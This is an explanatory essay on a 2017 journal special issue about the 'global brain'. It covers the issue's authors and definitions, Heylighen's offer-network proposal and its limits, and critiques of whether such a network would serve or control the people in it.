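# The 2017 special issue on the global brain as a model of the future information society

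## What the special issue is and what it means by a global brain

"Global brain" is a name for all the world's people, their computers and the links between them, considered as one network that solves problems and coordinates action. Versions of the idea long predate the Internet. Since the 1990s a small circle of researchers around the Vrije Universiteit Brussel has tried to develop it into a scientific theory. In January 2017 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published a special issue on the global brain as "a model of the future information society".

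### How the issue came about

Francis Heylighen and Marta Lenartowicz edited the issue. Heylighen, a professor in Brussels, studies how complex organization arises and becomes intelligent. Lenartowicz, a social scientist with a doctorate in humanistic management, was managing director of the Global Brain Institute from 2015 to 2018, according to her biography at the Center Leo Apostel (CLEA). CLEA is the interdisciplinary research center at Heylighen's university that houses the institute.

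The institute grew out of the Global Brain Group, an older and looser body. Heylighen writes in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011) that in 1996 he came into contact with Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician who was designing algorithms for an intelligent computer system on a global scale. The two founded the group, and most of the people then working on the subject joined. They communicated mainly through a mailing list. The group's first workshop, in Brussels in July 2001, had room for thirty people. One of its goals, according to the announcement, Principia Cybernetica Web's *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain* (2001), was to agree on what "global brain" meant. The institute was founded in 2012, according to Peters's *Wiring the global brain* (2019), with a "substantial donation" from the foundation of the technology investor Yuri Milner, as CLEA reports.

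In June 2015 the Global Brain Institute held what its announcement called the first international conference on the global brain. The conference was one track of a much larger summit in Vienna on the information society. According to Levine in *The Information Society at the Crossroads*, about 350 people at the summit heard 273 papers. Speakers in the track submitted a short abstract, and the institute promised in its *Call for papers* to invite them to write it up afterwards for a peer-reviewed special issue of this journal. At least one paper in the issue clearly began that way, since Veitas and Weinbaum (2015) presented *Living Cognitive Society* in Vienna and published a paper under the same title in 2017.

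Such an issue was planned before Vienna. An early manuscript of Heylighen's historical review is headed "submitted to" the same journal, for a "special issue on the Global Brain". The manuscript is probably years older than the 2011 version, since it describes the rise of the computer network as the event of the past decade, while the published text says the past two decades. The review came out in an almanac on evolution instead of the journal.

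RePEc's listing of volume 114, in an open index of economics papers, shows nine pieces on the global brain:

- Pages 1–6: Heylighen and Lenartowicz (2017), *The Global Brain as a model of the future information society*, the introduction.
- Pages 7–15: Breyer, Heinonen and Ruotsalainen, *New consciousness*, a vision of society and energy within the planet's limits.
- Pages 16–26: Veitas and Weinbaum, *Living Cognitive Society*, on society as a cognitive system and how to govern it.
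- Pages 27–34: Busseniers, *Let's interplay!*, on whether co-evolution enables or constrains.
- Pages 35–42: Lenartowicz, *Creatures of the semiosphere*, on a "problematic third party" beside humans and technology (the semiosphere is Juri Lotman's term for the whole space of signs and meanings in which communication takes place).
- Pages 43–47: Rosenblum, *Power and politics*, on both as a threat to the global brain.
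- Pages 48–64: Last (2017), *Global Commons in the Global Brain*, on resources that their users manage under shared rules, outside both state and market.
- Pages 65–73: Goertzel, Goertzel and Goertzel (2017), *The global brain and the emerging economy of abundance*, on open collaboration and exchange networks.
- Pages 74–85: Heylighen, *Towards an intelligent network for matching offer and demand*, on what might succeed the sharing economy.

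The special issue ends before page 86, where a paper on technology transfer from universities to industry begins. No later paper in the volume has the global brain in its title. The unrelated papers include Frey and Osborne's *The future of employment*, a widely cited estimate of how many jobs computers could take over.

The issue is largely the work of one school. Heylighen, Lenartowicz, Busseniers, Last, Veitas and Weinbaum sat on the scientific committee of the Vienna track and together wrote six of the issue's nine pieces. Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote a seventh, had co-founded the Global Brain Group. Agreement among these authors is therefore weak evidence for the idea, and their disagreements deserve more attention than they would in a mixed collection. The introduction soon found readers outside the school. *Futures of a distributed memory* (Roth, Clark and colleagues, 2017), published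 in the same journal in May 2017, builds on it.

### The definition and its parts

Heylighen sorts the predecessors of the idea into three lines of thought. Organicists such as the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer saw society as a living body, with institutions as its organs and railways as its arteries. Heylighen faults them for overlooking conflict and so lending support to the existing order. The encyclopedists, among them the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet and the novelist H. G. Wells, wanted one constantly updated record of all knowledge, available to everyone, but they trusted central planning too much. The emergentists expected a higher mind to arise once humanity was connected closely enough, but never explained how. They included Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and paleontologist, and later the physicist Peter Russell, who coined the phrase "global brain".

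The 2017 introduction draws on all of these and defines the global brain in two slightly different ways. In the abstract, Heylighen and Lenartowicz define it as the "distributed intelligence emerging from all human and technological agents" that interact through the Internet, and in the text as the "self-organizing, adaptive network" that all people form with their information and communication technologies. The first definition describes an ability and the second describes the network that is supposed to have it, roughly like the difference between "mind" and "brain". The second is more useful because the network plainly exists, and one can then ask whether it has the ability.

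"Self-organizing" means that order comes from the parts adjusting to one another, without a plan or director. Heylighen's 2014 talk *The Global Brain* described a mechanism for this. People and devices are agents, joined by links of different strengths. Problems, opportunities and questions, which he calls challenges, travel along these links. Whenever an agent benefits from a challenge, the link that brought it grows stronger. Over time, without anyone surveying the whole network, the useful links carry more challenges and the useless ones disappear.

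A superorganism is an organism whose parts are themselves organisms, such as an ant colony. According to the introduction, people have become so interdependent that global society is already a superorganism. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, which Heylighen wrote for the earlier mailing list, describes industry as the superorganism's metabolism, which turns ores, water and oil into goods, moves them to where people need them, and recycles or excretes the remains. But interdependence alone does not make an organism, since two armies at war also depend closely on each other's moves. Heylighen was more cautious in 2011. Drawing on evolutionary biology, he argued that competing individuals rarely merge into a cooperating whole, because the whole needs defenses against free riders, who profit from the efforts of others and contribute nothing. He concluded that humanity "cannot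 as yet be viewed as a superorganism". The 2017 definition does not mention free riders.

The network is meant to act as this superorganism's nervous system. In a passage that Peters quotes, the editors say its function is to coordinate the activities inside the organism, making them more efficient and coherent, with as little friction or conflict as possible. The analogy therefore implies that a better-connected society should have less friction, and that a network that mostly helped people quarrel would be a poor nervous system even if it were fast.

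The last claim is that the intelligence is not located in any particular person, organization or computer. Distributed intelligence is an ability to solve problems that arises from the interactions of many people and machines. Spencer thought the comparison between society and an animal failed here, because an animal concentrates consciousness in one small part and society does not. In the introduction, Heylighen and Lenartowicz in effect reply to him by rejecting the "homunculus fallacy", the idea that a little person inside the head monitors and controls the body. A brain is made up of many neurons, with none in charge. This is a fair answer about control, but it doesn't address Spencer's point about feeling, since a brain without a controller still belongs to one creature that feels, and nobody has shown that global society is such a creature.

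The step from many separate people to one such system would be a metasystem transition, the Russian-American computer scientist Valentin Turchin's term for separate systems becoming coordinated as one higher-order system. The standard example is the evolution of many-celled organisms from single cells. The editors believe humanity is in the middle of such a transition now, so the global brain is still forming. That makes the claim harder to refute, because any missing feature may still develop.

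### What a global brain is not

In a global brain, people build on one another's contributions. They can arrive at something that none of them had, such as an encyclopedia or a computer program, but they can also make mistakes together. This differs from averaging a crowd's guesses. If a thousand people guess the weight of an ox, the mean is often close because their errors cancel, but this happens only if people guess independently.

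The global brain also differs from a single superintelligent machine. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, artificial intelligence tries to build a system that is intelligent on its own, while global brain research tries to amplify the intelligence that people already have, alone and in groups. The FAQ was referring to closed programs that engineers had to supply with knowledge. Language models have since learned from the documents that were meant to feed the global brain, so the distinction is now less clear. *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, a 2024 philosophical paper, starts from "hyperintelligent AI" and arrives at a global brain in which humans are "nodes". Under the Brussels definition, a powerful machine could be one agent in the network. If it made most of the decisions, the intelligence would be concentrated in that machine and the definition would no longer fit.

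A global brain also differs from a world government, which would decide for everyone and enforce its decisions. Not everyone has drawn this distinction so sharply. Robert Muller, a former United Nations official whom Heylighen cites, considered the UN and its associated organizations part of the Earth's brain, and in the issue itself Last expects a "control organization beyond markets and nation-states". A network can also be controlled without a government, and Peters objects that the account leaves out ownership. Content on the Internet may be free while a few companies own the undersea cables, and he cites figures that put the big content companies' share of international bandwidth at more than half. Owning cables does not give a company control over what people think or decide together. Still, "no one is in control" is a claim about facts, and it would be only partly true if four or five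 firms owned the cables.

### Wikipedia, markets and the charge of metaphor

The organizers of the 2001 workshop set four conditions for the systems they wanted to hear about, which are a useful test of what counts as a global brain. The system must consist of interacting people and technology. It must show some brain-like property, such as learning, deciding or solving problems. That property must come from many components rather than one or a few. And the system's applications or implications must be at least potentially global.

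Wikipedia seems to meet most of the conditions for a global brain. Its editors and software interact, no author is responsible for the whole, and by 2010 it had over three million articles in English and versions in more than 200 other languages. Editors coordinate through what biologists call stigmergy, in which each edit leaves a trace on the page that prompts the next person to correct or extend it. The second condition is doubtful because, although Wikipedia's editors and software store knowledge and correct errors, the project is not meant to solve problems. Heylighen concluded that Wikipedia approaches the "world memory" of Otlet and Wells but is still far from an active, autonomous global brain.

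A market, by contrast, stores little, but it determines every day who makes what and who gets it, and no participant needs to understand the whole. A village market with almost no technology fails the first condition. A modern stock exchange meets all four, though few people would call it a brain. The conditions were meant to keep a workshop on its subject, so they shouldn't be treated as a precise definition. The introduction's definition is stricter in one respect, since it requires all people and a cohesive whole. By that standard, Wikipedia and the stock exchange are at most parts of a global brain. It remains unclear how cohesive the whole would need to be for the word "brain" to add anything to "world economy plus Internet".

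Heylighen has long accepted that the idea must get beyond metaphor. He rejected a popular argument by the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress that the Earth would soon hold as many people as a brain holds neurons, some ten billion. Heylighen pointed out that the brain has nearer a hundred billion neurons, and that matching numbers would explain nothing anyway. He asks for concrete mechanisms, and in the 1990s he and his student Johan Bollen designed one. When a reader visits two web pages in quick succession, the link between them gains weight, or a new link appears. Links that stay below a minimum weight disappear from view. The design copies a learning rule in the brain, where neurons that fire in close succession become more strongly connected. The system is easy to run on one server, but running it across the whole web would require either a protocol that every server accepts or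 a giant central database. Principia Cybernetica Web concedes that such a database would fit poorly with the idea of a distributed brain.

A mechanism for learning links also does not explain why the parts should cooperate. Heylighen's answer to the problem of free riders was that groups press their members to conform, and that groups with more cooperative rules then outcompete the others. This may explain cooperation in tribes and nations, but it is much less convincing for the planet, because a single global society has no rivals to outcompete. Animal brains, by contrast, arose by selection among many animals. According to the abstracts of the 2001 workshop, Bruce Edmonds of Manchester Metropolitan University had already argued there that internal evolutionary processes could make up a brain but could not produce one. Heylighen's other, stronger reply is that knowledge does not shrink when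 people share it, so a free rider on the web takes nothing from anyone. This argument applies to encyclopedias and software, but not to oil or land.

Finally, the claim needs to be tested with a measurement that could show it to be false. The institute set out to study effects on education, democracy, peace, well-being and other "measures of globally intelligent organization", in the list that Peters reproduces. These measure whether a society is doing well, and any of them can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the network. A sharper test would be to keep the people the same, change only the connections between them, and check whether the group then solved problems that it could not solve before. The simulation that the institute was building, with its agents and challenges, could run that experiment on artificial populations. Testing real populations would require building a working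 system and observing what people did with it. The introduction ends with a candidate for such a system, the offer network, in which software matches what people offer with what they need.

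## Intelligence as the matching of offers and needs

The offer network rests on a theory of what a mind is. In *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand*, Heylighen defines a mind broadly enough that a person, a computer program and a whole society can all qualify. A mind perceives its situation, interprets it in light of its desires, acts, and then perceives again to see whether the action was enough. If society works this way too, its economy is part of its thinking, and software that better connects people who need things with people who have them would make society more intelligent.

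### Rules, queries and chains

In Heylighen's account, knowledge consists of condition-action rules of the form a → b, meaning "if a, then b". Some rules lead directly to an action, such as tired → rest. Others lead to another condition, which can trigger a further rule, as in tiger → predator, predator → danger, danger → flee. A plus sign joins conditions or actions, as in flee + jungle → locate tree + climb tree. Every rule has a strength between 0 and 1, and a strength of 1 makes its conclusion certain. If rules compete, the strongest applies; if several apply together, each counts in proportion to its strength. The mind learns by strengthening the rules that have worked. Heylighen takes this model from the "production rule systems" of artificial intelligence, and his own contribution is to apply it to society.

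A need is a query, written as a rule with its left side blank: ? → b. Its strength is its importance relative to other needs. Satisfying it means finding something on offer from which a chain of rules leads to b. Heylighen gives an abstract example with three rules: a → c + d, c + e → f, and f → b.

Only f → b yields b, so b requires f. Only c + e → f yields f, so f requires both c and e. The rule a → c + d supplies c from a, but no rule yields e, so somebody must already have e on offer. Heylighen passes over this requirement when he presents a as the answer to the query. The whole chain amounts to a + e → b + d, which leaves d at the end although nobody asked for it. For example, if a is grapes, c juice, d seeds, e yeast, f wine and b a wedding toast, the grapes cannot become wine without yeast, and the seeds are left over.

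This search from the need towards the offer is backward chaining. Forward chaining starts from what exists and applies rules until they produce something that somebody wants. Heylighen would use it on waste, which he treats as an offer without conditions. His example is grape seeds, which can be made into cooking oil.

In society, people, firms and machines carry out the rules, and none of them can do everything. Each agent solves what it can and passes on the rest, a process that Heylighen described in his 2014 talk and calls challenge propagation. In his example, a person looking for a date asks Carl, who asks Lisa, who asks Peter, Tom and Beth. Word of mouth is slow and often fails, but software on the Internet could send the request directly to the person best placed to answer it.

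However, a model of reasoning does not carry over directly to an economy, because reasoning does not use up its premises, while a loaf of bread can be eaten only once. A program that treated offers as ordinary premises could promise the same piano to two parties on the same evening, so an economy needs rules that track what has already been used or promised.

### From barter to loops

The name and basic design of the offer network come from Ben Goertzel, who set them out in a 2015 book chapter, *Beyond Money*. The idea was already under discussion in Brussels in 2014. A forwarded email thread, *Fwd* (Monson, 2014), preserves part of the argument, in which Heylighen wanted to understand and simulate the system before anyone built it. Goertzel and Heylighen both spoke at a meeting in Brussels in December 2015. The invitation, the Global Brain Institute's *Workshop on Offer Networks and Sharing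 Economy* (2015), described the meeting as introducing a "very recently formulated new vision".

Barter is difficult because a person who has A and wants B must find someone who has B and wants A. To solve this, Goertzel proposes writing every offered deal as a rule, where A → B means that someone will give B if they receive A. Software can then look for chains of deals that form a loop.

Suppose Ana bakes bread and needs her bicycle repaired, Bram repairs bicycles and wants Dutch lessons, and Chloé teaches Dutch and wants bread. No two of them can trade, because in each pair only one person offers what the other wants. But their rules (repair → bread, lessons → repair and bread → lessons) form a loop, so all three get what they want if Bram fixes Ana's bicycle, Ana bakes for Chloé, and Chloé teaches Bram.

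But if each of them insists on receiving before giving, nothing happens. One loaf given away without conditions would start the loop, which is partly why Heylighen wants to add gifts to Goertzel's barter. He notes that anthropologists have found communities without money relying on gifts rather than barter.

He develops the mathematics in a companion paper, *The offer network protocol* (2016), which appeared in a February 2017 journal issue. There the matching software has to find self-sustaining subnetworks, in which someone produces every resource that someone consumes. Plain inference does not track this balance. In terms of amounts, each rule j must be able to run some positive number of times vⱼ such that, for every resource i, the sum over all rules of (amount produced − amount consumed) × vⱼ is at least zero. Ana, Bram and Chloé meet this condition with one round each. If Chloé wanted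 two loaves per lesson while Ana baked only one per repair, every good would still have a producer and a consumer, but no values of vⱼ would meet the condition.

The underlying theory, Chemical Organization Theory, deals with abstract reactions, so it cannot guarantee that anyone knows a practical way to turn a given kind of waste back into something useful. Heylighen therefore goes too far in believing that it demonstrates that full recycling is achievable. *Relational agency* (2022) applies the same condition to self-contained ecosystems and cells, but ecosystems receive sunlight from outside. A self-sustaining subnetwork can also leave people out. If Daan offers accordion music that nobody wants, the loop of three continues without him.

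Heylighen's version of the network covers much more than swaps. An offer can be a gift, a skill or a truckload of waste, and a need can be a collective one such as clean air. In his longest example, a party host wants live piano music. The software applies the rule pianist + piano + playing → live piano music and splits the request into smaller ones. Some constraints are hard (the truck that moves the piano must be large enough) and others are soft (the pianist should be good and live nearby). One guest lends the piano, another drives the truck, a third helps to lift the piano, and the pianist comes for the food and the company.

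Heylighen expects one universal protocol to absorb existing sharing platforms, as the Internet's protocol absorbed the separate computer networks of the 1980s. Today a traveler who needs a ride and could lend out a room must use two websites, and lending the room earns no credit towards the ride. The comparison with the Internet makes the idea look somewhat easier than it is, because Internet protocols move data regardless of what the data mean, while an offer protocol would need a shared vocabulary for everything that anyone on Earth might want. Heylighen concedes that building one would be slow and hard.

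Ben, Ted and Zarathustra Goertzel connect offer networks with two older forms of cooperation, mutualism and open collaboration. Mutualism is a tradition in which producers trade with and extend credit to one another without paying a profit to outside owners. Open collaboration is how volunteers write free software and encyclopedias. The Goertzels link both to an "automated commons". Heylighen credits this term to Last's paper on the global commons and explains it as a space in which anyone can share anything. The Goertzels' keywords also include artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

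### Poverty, inequality, and booms and busts

Heylighen writes that a network that matches offers with needs could "in principle" resolve poverty, inequality, and booms and busts. He blames all three on feedback that money makes possible. A person who falls ill needs more but can pay for less, so market demand falls just as the need grows. Wealthy people can buy investments that make them wealthier. Speculators buy because prices are rising, which pushes prices up further.

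Matching alone would do little for the poor, because a loop serves people who have something that others want. Heylighen recognizes this and relies on a surplus of free offers, which would come from altruism, from information that costs nothing to copy, and from automation that makes goods nearly free. If these fall short, he proposes a "universal basic offer" of food, shelter, medical care and education. A government would at first buy these with ordinary taxes. Later, firms might owe a community service, such as a builder putting up some social housing for free. All of this is redistribution, and it would relieve poverty even without an offer network. The network might play a much smaller part by helping to get the right goods to the right people.

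Automation may also leave too much scarcity for the scheme to work. Hibbard (2012) argued in *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money*, an earlier reply to Goertzel, that some things would keep their economic value even if machines could manufacture huge quantities of everything. His first example was "intelligent matter", such as brains.

The case on inequality is weaker still. Heylighen would replace money with a reputation score that rises in proportion to the quantity and quality of what a person has offered, and people with a high score would more easily get what they ask for. Those who start with more can offer more. He would also weight each person's ratings of others by that person's own reputation, on the model of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. Both features favor people who already have a high reputation, which is the kind of feedback he objects to in money. He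 says that in a gift economy children, the old and the ill lose no standing when they cannot give back. This safeguard works because neighbors know who is ill, and a worldwide system would have to find that out.

Whether such a system would avoid booms and busts depends largely on whether it would really do without money, since people can hoard and speculate with any good that serves as money. In *Re*, a message about an "economy of plenty", Yudkowsky (1997) answered a critic who asked why the most marketable good in a complex barter economy would not become money, as gold and silver had. Yudkowsky expected something similar, with food and medical supplies becoming "exchange nexuses", units in which people explained prices. In the thread that Monson forwarded, the governance researcher Shann Turnbull cited a Bank of England paper that similarly concluded that money reduces the information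 people need, and that cheaper electronic barter will not remove this advantage.

### Valuation without prices

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek had described the underlying difficulty seventy years earlier in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The real task, he wrote, is to use knowledge "not given to anyone in its totality" (reprinted in Watkins, *Friedrich von Hayek and the Price System*). He granted that only a problem of logic would remain if we had all the relevant information, a given set of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means. His example is tin (quoted in Lawrence University's *Hayek on the Price System*, 2013). If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises and users economize without needing to know which of the two happened.

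An inference engine can solve Hayek's problem of logic, but only after people have entered what they have, what they want and what they would accept instead, and have kept this information up to date. Many people don't know what they want or would accept until they see what is on offer.

Heylighen does not cite Hayek, but he has a reasonable reply to the worry about central planning. He accepts that prices balance supply and demand without a planner. He objects that a single number leaves out too much, such as beauty, sustainability or effects on the neighbors, and that people often cannot rank two things at all. His network would carry this richer information, and participants could keep some of the rules in their heads. But he does not explain how to compare different kinds of investment. Where several chains lead to b, he wants the one that takes "the minimum investment of action". If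 one chain uses ten hours of a nurse's time and another a tonne of steel, somebody has to decide which investment is smaller.

A program can decide, but it needs a common scale. In the emails that Monson forwarded, Goertzel sketched a clearinghouse that would score each possible set of exchanges. The score is zero if anyone has to do something against their will, and otherwise the sum of the weights that all the participants attach to what they give and get. So the software still uses a single number. Linear programming, the standard method for allocating limited resources, also produces a "shadow price" for each resource as a by-product, which is the gain from having one more unit of it. An offer network might therefore work without money that people can accumulate, but it's hard to see how it could work without prices.

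The problem is worse for large projects than for the piano party, where the helpers are coming anyway. In the same thread David Weinbaum, a member of the Brussels group who liked the idea, asked how an offer network would produce silicon chips, build a highway between two cities or develop an Ebola vaccine. Such work involves thousands of agents, budgets, legal steps and years of planning under uncertainty. He found no way to do it and dismissed his own tentative suggestion as "hand waving".

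### Incentives, trust and conflicting wants

A query's strength determines how much weight it gets against other people's queries, so everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Economists have solved a simple version of this problem with an algorithm called top trading cycles, which *Barter Exchange via Friends' Friends* (2020) builds on. Each person brings one item and points to the owner of the item they like best. At least one loop must form, and the people in it trade and leave before the others point again. Nobody can gain by lying about what they prefer. This is no longer true once people bring several items each, as they would in any real economy.

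People also need a reason to work and to improve how they work. *Offer Networks Implicitly Encourage Optimization and Automation*, a short post on Zarathustra Goertzel's website, argues that offer networks encourage efficiency because good matching software would not assign eight suppliers to eight requests that one supplier could satisfy. This explains why the software would favor the efficient supplier, but not what that supplier would gain from serving eight people. Heylighen would have to answer with reputation, together with altruism, curiosity and a game-like interface. These motives do sustain Wikipedia, but he offers no evidence that they would get people to clean sewers.

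Loops are also fragile. If each participant independently keeps a promise 95 percent of the time, a loop of three succeeds about 86 percent of the time and a loop of ten only about 60 percent. Heylighen points out that reputation systems keep sellers honest in online marketplaces, but those marketplaces also have a company that handles payments and disputes, and he hopes to eliminate such intermediaries. *A Case for a Currencyless Economy Based on Bartering with Smart Contracts* (2020) cites a paper on this obstacle, Pagnia and Gärtner's "On the impossibility of fair exchange without a trusted third party". Some intermediary will probably still be needed, even if it is only shared software.

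Finally, some wants conflict, as when one group wants to turn a forest into fields and another wants to protect the species living there. Heylighen expects an intelligent network to find a trade-off or, better, a solution that satisfies both. If neither exists, one side loses, and he gives no rule for choosing which. If ratings weighted by reputation settled the matter, people with high reputations would decide, and Rosenblum, in the special issue, treats concentrated power as a threat to the whole project.

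### Simulations, and the purchasing agents of 2026

Heylighen called the offer network "little more than a promising idea" and expected it to take decades and to coexist with money for a long time. He planned small experiments in which people could offer or request anything. He suggested using the Web of Needs, a system for publishing both needs and offers, as the platform. Research Studios Austria's *Web of Needs in a Nutshell* explains that publishing needs is useful because goods in a market are on display while needs are invisible, so buyers have to walk from kiosk to kiosk.

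There seems to be no record of people trading through an offer network. The work that followed consisted of simulations. Zarathustra Goertzel wrote a master's thesis on the subject in Copenhagen in 2017. SingularityNET, Ben Goertzel's project for an online marketplace of AI services, took up the idea in its *Offer Network* (2018). The main developer was Viktoras Veitas, Heylighen's doctoral student.

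SingularityNET's *Experiment #1* tested whether software could find loops. The researchers generated a network of artificial agents, hid a chain of matching items among them, and added one agent whose deal would close the chain into a loop. They compared a central search, which examines the whole network, with a decentralized one, in which each agent explores only its own surroundings. After 1,554 simulations, they concluded that central search was not feasible for very large networks. Decentralized search often missed the loop when agents had random connections, unless it reached very far. It was reliable in "small-world" networks, where a few steps link any two agents, if the search covered the network's full width. The runs plotted by size had between 50 and 800 agents, but the researchers were aiming for networks with millions of nodes.

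These results concern search, which is the easiest part to simulate. The artificial agents had no reason to lie, default or change their minds. SingularityNET's *Decentralized computing in OfferNet(s)* left carrying out the exchanges to later experiments, and the software described each item by a single number between 0 and 1. The plans in SingularityNET's *Implementation* also reintroduce money, counting a payment in digital tokens as one more kind of offer. Veitas (2019), in *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems*, still called offer networks a "work-in-progress concept" and did not attempt to model a whole economy.

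Software that matches needs to offers has since developed in a different way, as the personal agents of 2026, which are AI programs that look for what a user needs and buy it for them.

These agents get around one of the obstacles that worried Heylighen, who thought ordinary language was too ambiguous for stating needs. A user can now describe a need in plain words and answer questions about it. But the agents otherwise differ greatly from his design. They run on the platforms of competing companies, which he wanted to replace with a public protocol, and they don't enter the user's need in a shared database where a stranger's offer could be matched to it. Instead, they search one seller after another on the buyer's behalf and then pay. Such an agent could book a ride for the traveler who has a room to lend, but the room would help pay for the ride only if somebody rented it for money.

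## Whether the network would serve the people in it

A worldwide network that coordinates people might also end up ruling them. Heylighen and Lenartowicz treat this fear as one of several "dystopian misconceptions" at the end of their introduction. Three other papers in the issue, including one by Lenartowicz, give reasons to take it more seriously.

### The homunculus argument

The editors can see why the idea looks sinister. The Internet is reaching more places, holding more knowledge and affecting more of what people do, so it seems to be acquiring the classic attributes of God. The capital letters in "Global Brain" may also suggest that somebody is building a technological deity.

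Heylighen and Lenartowicz reply that this picture repeats the homunculus fallacy, the belief in a little person inside the head. In a real brain, countless parallel processes support one another or compete for attention, and whichever wins holds it only for a while. A global brain would likewise be a process, not an agent or an institution, so it would have no inner ruler who could become a dictator.

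The lack of a central controller is a good answer to anyone who expects a godlike machine with a will of its own, but it does not settle whom the network would serve. In the analogy, people are the neurons, and a brain works for the whole animal rather than for its neurons, many of which die during normal development. Some parts of a brain also matter more than others, even though none is in charge. A small injury to the brain stem can put a person in a coma, while a similar loss elsewhere may go unnoticed.

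In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), Heylighen responded to a related worry about totalitarianism by arguing that the superorganism model points towards more freedom and diversity. But he also predicted "a global consensus about values and standards". People who rejected that consensus would have no other society to move to.

### Why people might come out ahead

In a 2015 keynote, Heylighen offered the global brain as a counterweight to gloomy predictions, including those about superintelligent robots. The argument behind this optimism appears in Lenartowicz (2017), in *Creatures of the semiosphere*, who reports it before she criticizes it. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

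1. People already exist as intelligent beings, while the new forms of intelligence are only emerging.
2. People can therefore exert selective pressure on the newcomers. They build, buy, fund and ban technologies, and so determine which ones survive.
3. They will keep the technologies that best advance their collective well-being.
4. Nothing else selects strongly enough to push the result in a different direction.
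5. The network that emerges will therefore include people and have them as its main beneficiaries.

The domestication of wolves went roughly this way. People kept the animals that guarded camps and herded sheep, and the result was the dog.

However, people often choose things that harm them. In *Self-organization versus hierarchical organization*, a doctoral thesis that Heylighen supervised, Busseniers (2018) gives the example of sugar, which was rare and valuable in prehistoric times. People still crave it now that it is abundant enough to damage their health. Millions of separate purchases can also sustain a technology that few people would choose for society as a whole.

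### Social systems as a third party

Lenartowicz objects to the assumption that only people and technology are involved in selection. She adds a "problematic third party", social systems. She takes the concept from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom a social system consists of communications, not people. Each communication prompts others, and the system lasts as long as this continues. People carry the messages, but any one person can be replaced. Lenartowicz thinks such systems evolve in Lotman's semiosphere, the space of signs and meanings, and they are the "creatures" in her title.

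Suppose a government opens an office during a fuel shortage to issue permits for heating oil. By the time the shortage ends, banks require a permit number for a mortgage, the tax form has a box for it, and the office must still answer every application. Clerks retire, and their successors learn the procedure from the files, even if each of them privately thinks the office is pointless. When the managers buy software, they choose a program that processes permits faster over one that would make permits unnecessary. Technology is then selected for keeping the permit system going, whether or not the system benefits anyone.

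Lenartowicz goes much further. She argues that since the Neolithic social systems have been able to develop into autonomous, intelligent agents, and that they, not individual humans, may be the most advanced intelligence on Earth. Whether this is plausible depends largely on the definition of intelligence. She builds on Heylighen's, and since he counts a whole society as a possible mind, it would be hard for him to deny that a ministry could be one too. But the permit office can undermine the selection argument without being intelligent, as long as it influences which software survives. This weaker claim is much easier to defend.

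She had been more hopeful two years earlier. In *Mere Impediments?*, her abstract for the Vienna conference, Lenartowicz (2015) argued that the boundaries around nations, classes and schools of thought form when a set of related meanings becomes self-contained and yields its own view of the world. For most of history only humans could reliably keep such meanings in circulation, so a social class had to own its members from birth to death. A factory could rely on contracts and written procedures, so it did not have to own anyone for life. A website can now sustain a movement such as Occupy with only occasional visits from people. In her account, people become freer because social systems depend less on them.

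By 2017 she was stressing that technology might emancipate the social systems as well, and she called for "a close watch" on them. The two kinds of emancipation can conflict. As long as the permit office depends on clerks, they can strike or quietly ignore the rules. If software reads the applications and writes the replies, the clerks are free to leave, but the office can keep running without them.

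### Structures that harden

The selection argument also assumes that people will keep their influence over what they have built. Busseniers (2017) doubts this in *Let's interplay! Does co-evolution enable or constrain?* People form a structure, which then shapes them. Over time it becomes rigid and acquires goals of its own, until people can no longer change it.

The thesis bases this partly on Heylighen's own account of how controllers arise. A medium through which people interact becomes a mediator that coordinates them, and finally a manager that initiates and controls what they do. The manager's goals may match theirs at first, but its main goal is usually to preserve itself.

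Such a manager may treat people well. An exploiter that takes too much destroys the people it lives on, so exploiters tend to evolve into "cultivators", who leave others enough to go on producing. Busseniers sees the welfare state as an example. Governments faced with strikes and sabotage granted voting rights and social programs, but the owners kept their factories. That reading is harsh, since the right to vote is itself a form of influence. Still, it shows a gap in the selection argument, because people could be the main beneficiaries of the network and have no say in it.

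Busseniers distinguishes three ways influence can be spread. Under a "dictator", one or a few people shape the whole. In a "shared world", everyone can partly shape their surroundings. The "not-my-meta-system" lies between these two: everyone keeps the structure going, but nobody can change it. The homunculus argument rules out only the dictator. Busseniers places most democratic countries in the middle category and uses it to explain conspiracy theories, whose followers correctly sense that the world is beyond their control but wrongly look for a secret ruler.

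A self-organizing network may be even harder to oppose than a king, because it has no central ruler for people to overthrow. Busseniers therefore asks whether an omnipresent and omnipotent global brain would be impossible to resist.

One proposed remedy is diversity. Local groups would act on their own decisions, even contradictory ones, rather than all carrying out one global decision. In a neighborhood, for instance, residents would start changing things, and others would build on the changes they liked. This suits projects that can stand alone, such as flower beds, better than systems whose parts have to connect, such as sewers.

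The other remedy is constant opposition, in which people push back as soon as anyone gets too far ahead. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found this in egalitarian societies, where the methods ranged from ridicule and disobedience to exile and execution. Such questions still draw interest in Brussels, where the organizers of a May 2025 symposium asked, in CLEA's *Complex Anarchism Symposium Vision Text*, how complexity theory and digital tools could help people organize without hierarchy.

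### A simulation of constant opposition

To test the second remedy, Busseniers simulated 1,000 agents over 100 rounds. Each agent has an amount of "fitness", which can stand for money or for influence over technology. In the standard version, an agent gains in proportion to what it already has, and all the others share the cost equally:

fᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(t) + k·fᵢ(t) − (k/(n−1))·Σ fⱼ(t)

Here fᵢ(t) is the fitness of agent i in round t, n is the number of agents, k is 0.1, and the sum covers every agent except i. No agent's fitness can fall below zero. An agent gains fitness only if it has more than the average of the others, and its lead over the average then grows by about 10 percent a round. At the end, two agents have almost all the fitness, and the richer one has about 700 units. The median is on the order of 10⁻⁶⁷.

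In the version with opposition, agents still gain a tenth of what they have, but they take it all from the richest agent. If that agent runs out, they take the rest from the next richest. At the end the median is 0.86, no agent has more than about 6, and the agent at the top keeps changing.

Busseniers had expected an even distribution, but a power law, in which a few agents have a lot and most have little, still returns every 25 rounds, though in a much milder form. The agents at the top then lose nearly everything and others take their place. The abstract of the 2017 paper is thus a little too optimistic in presenting the classical power law as avoidable.

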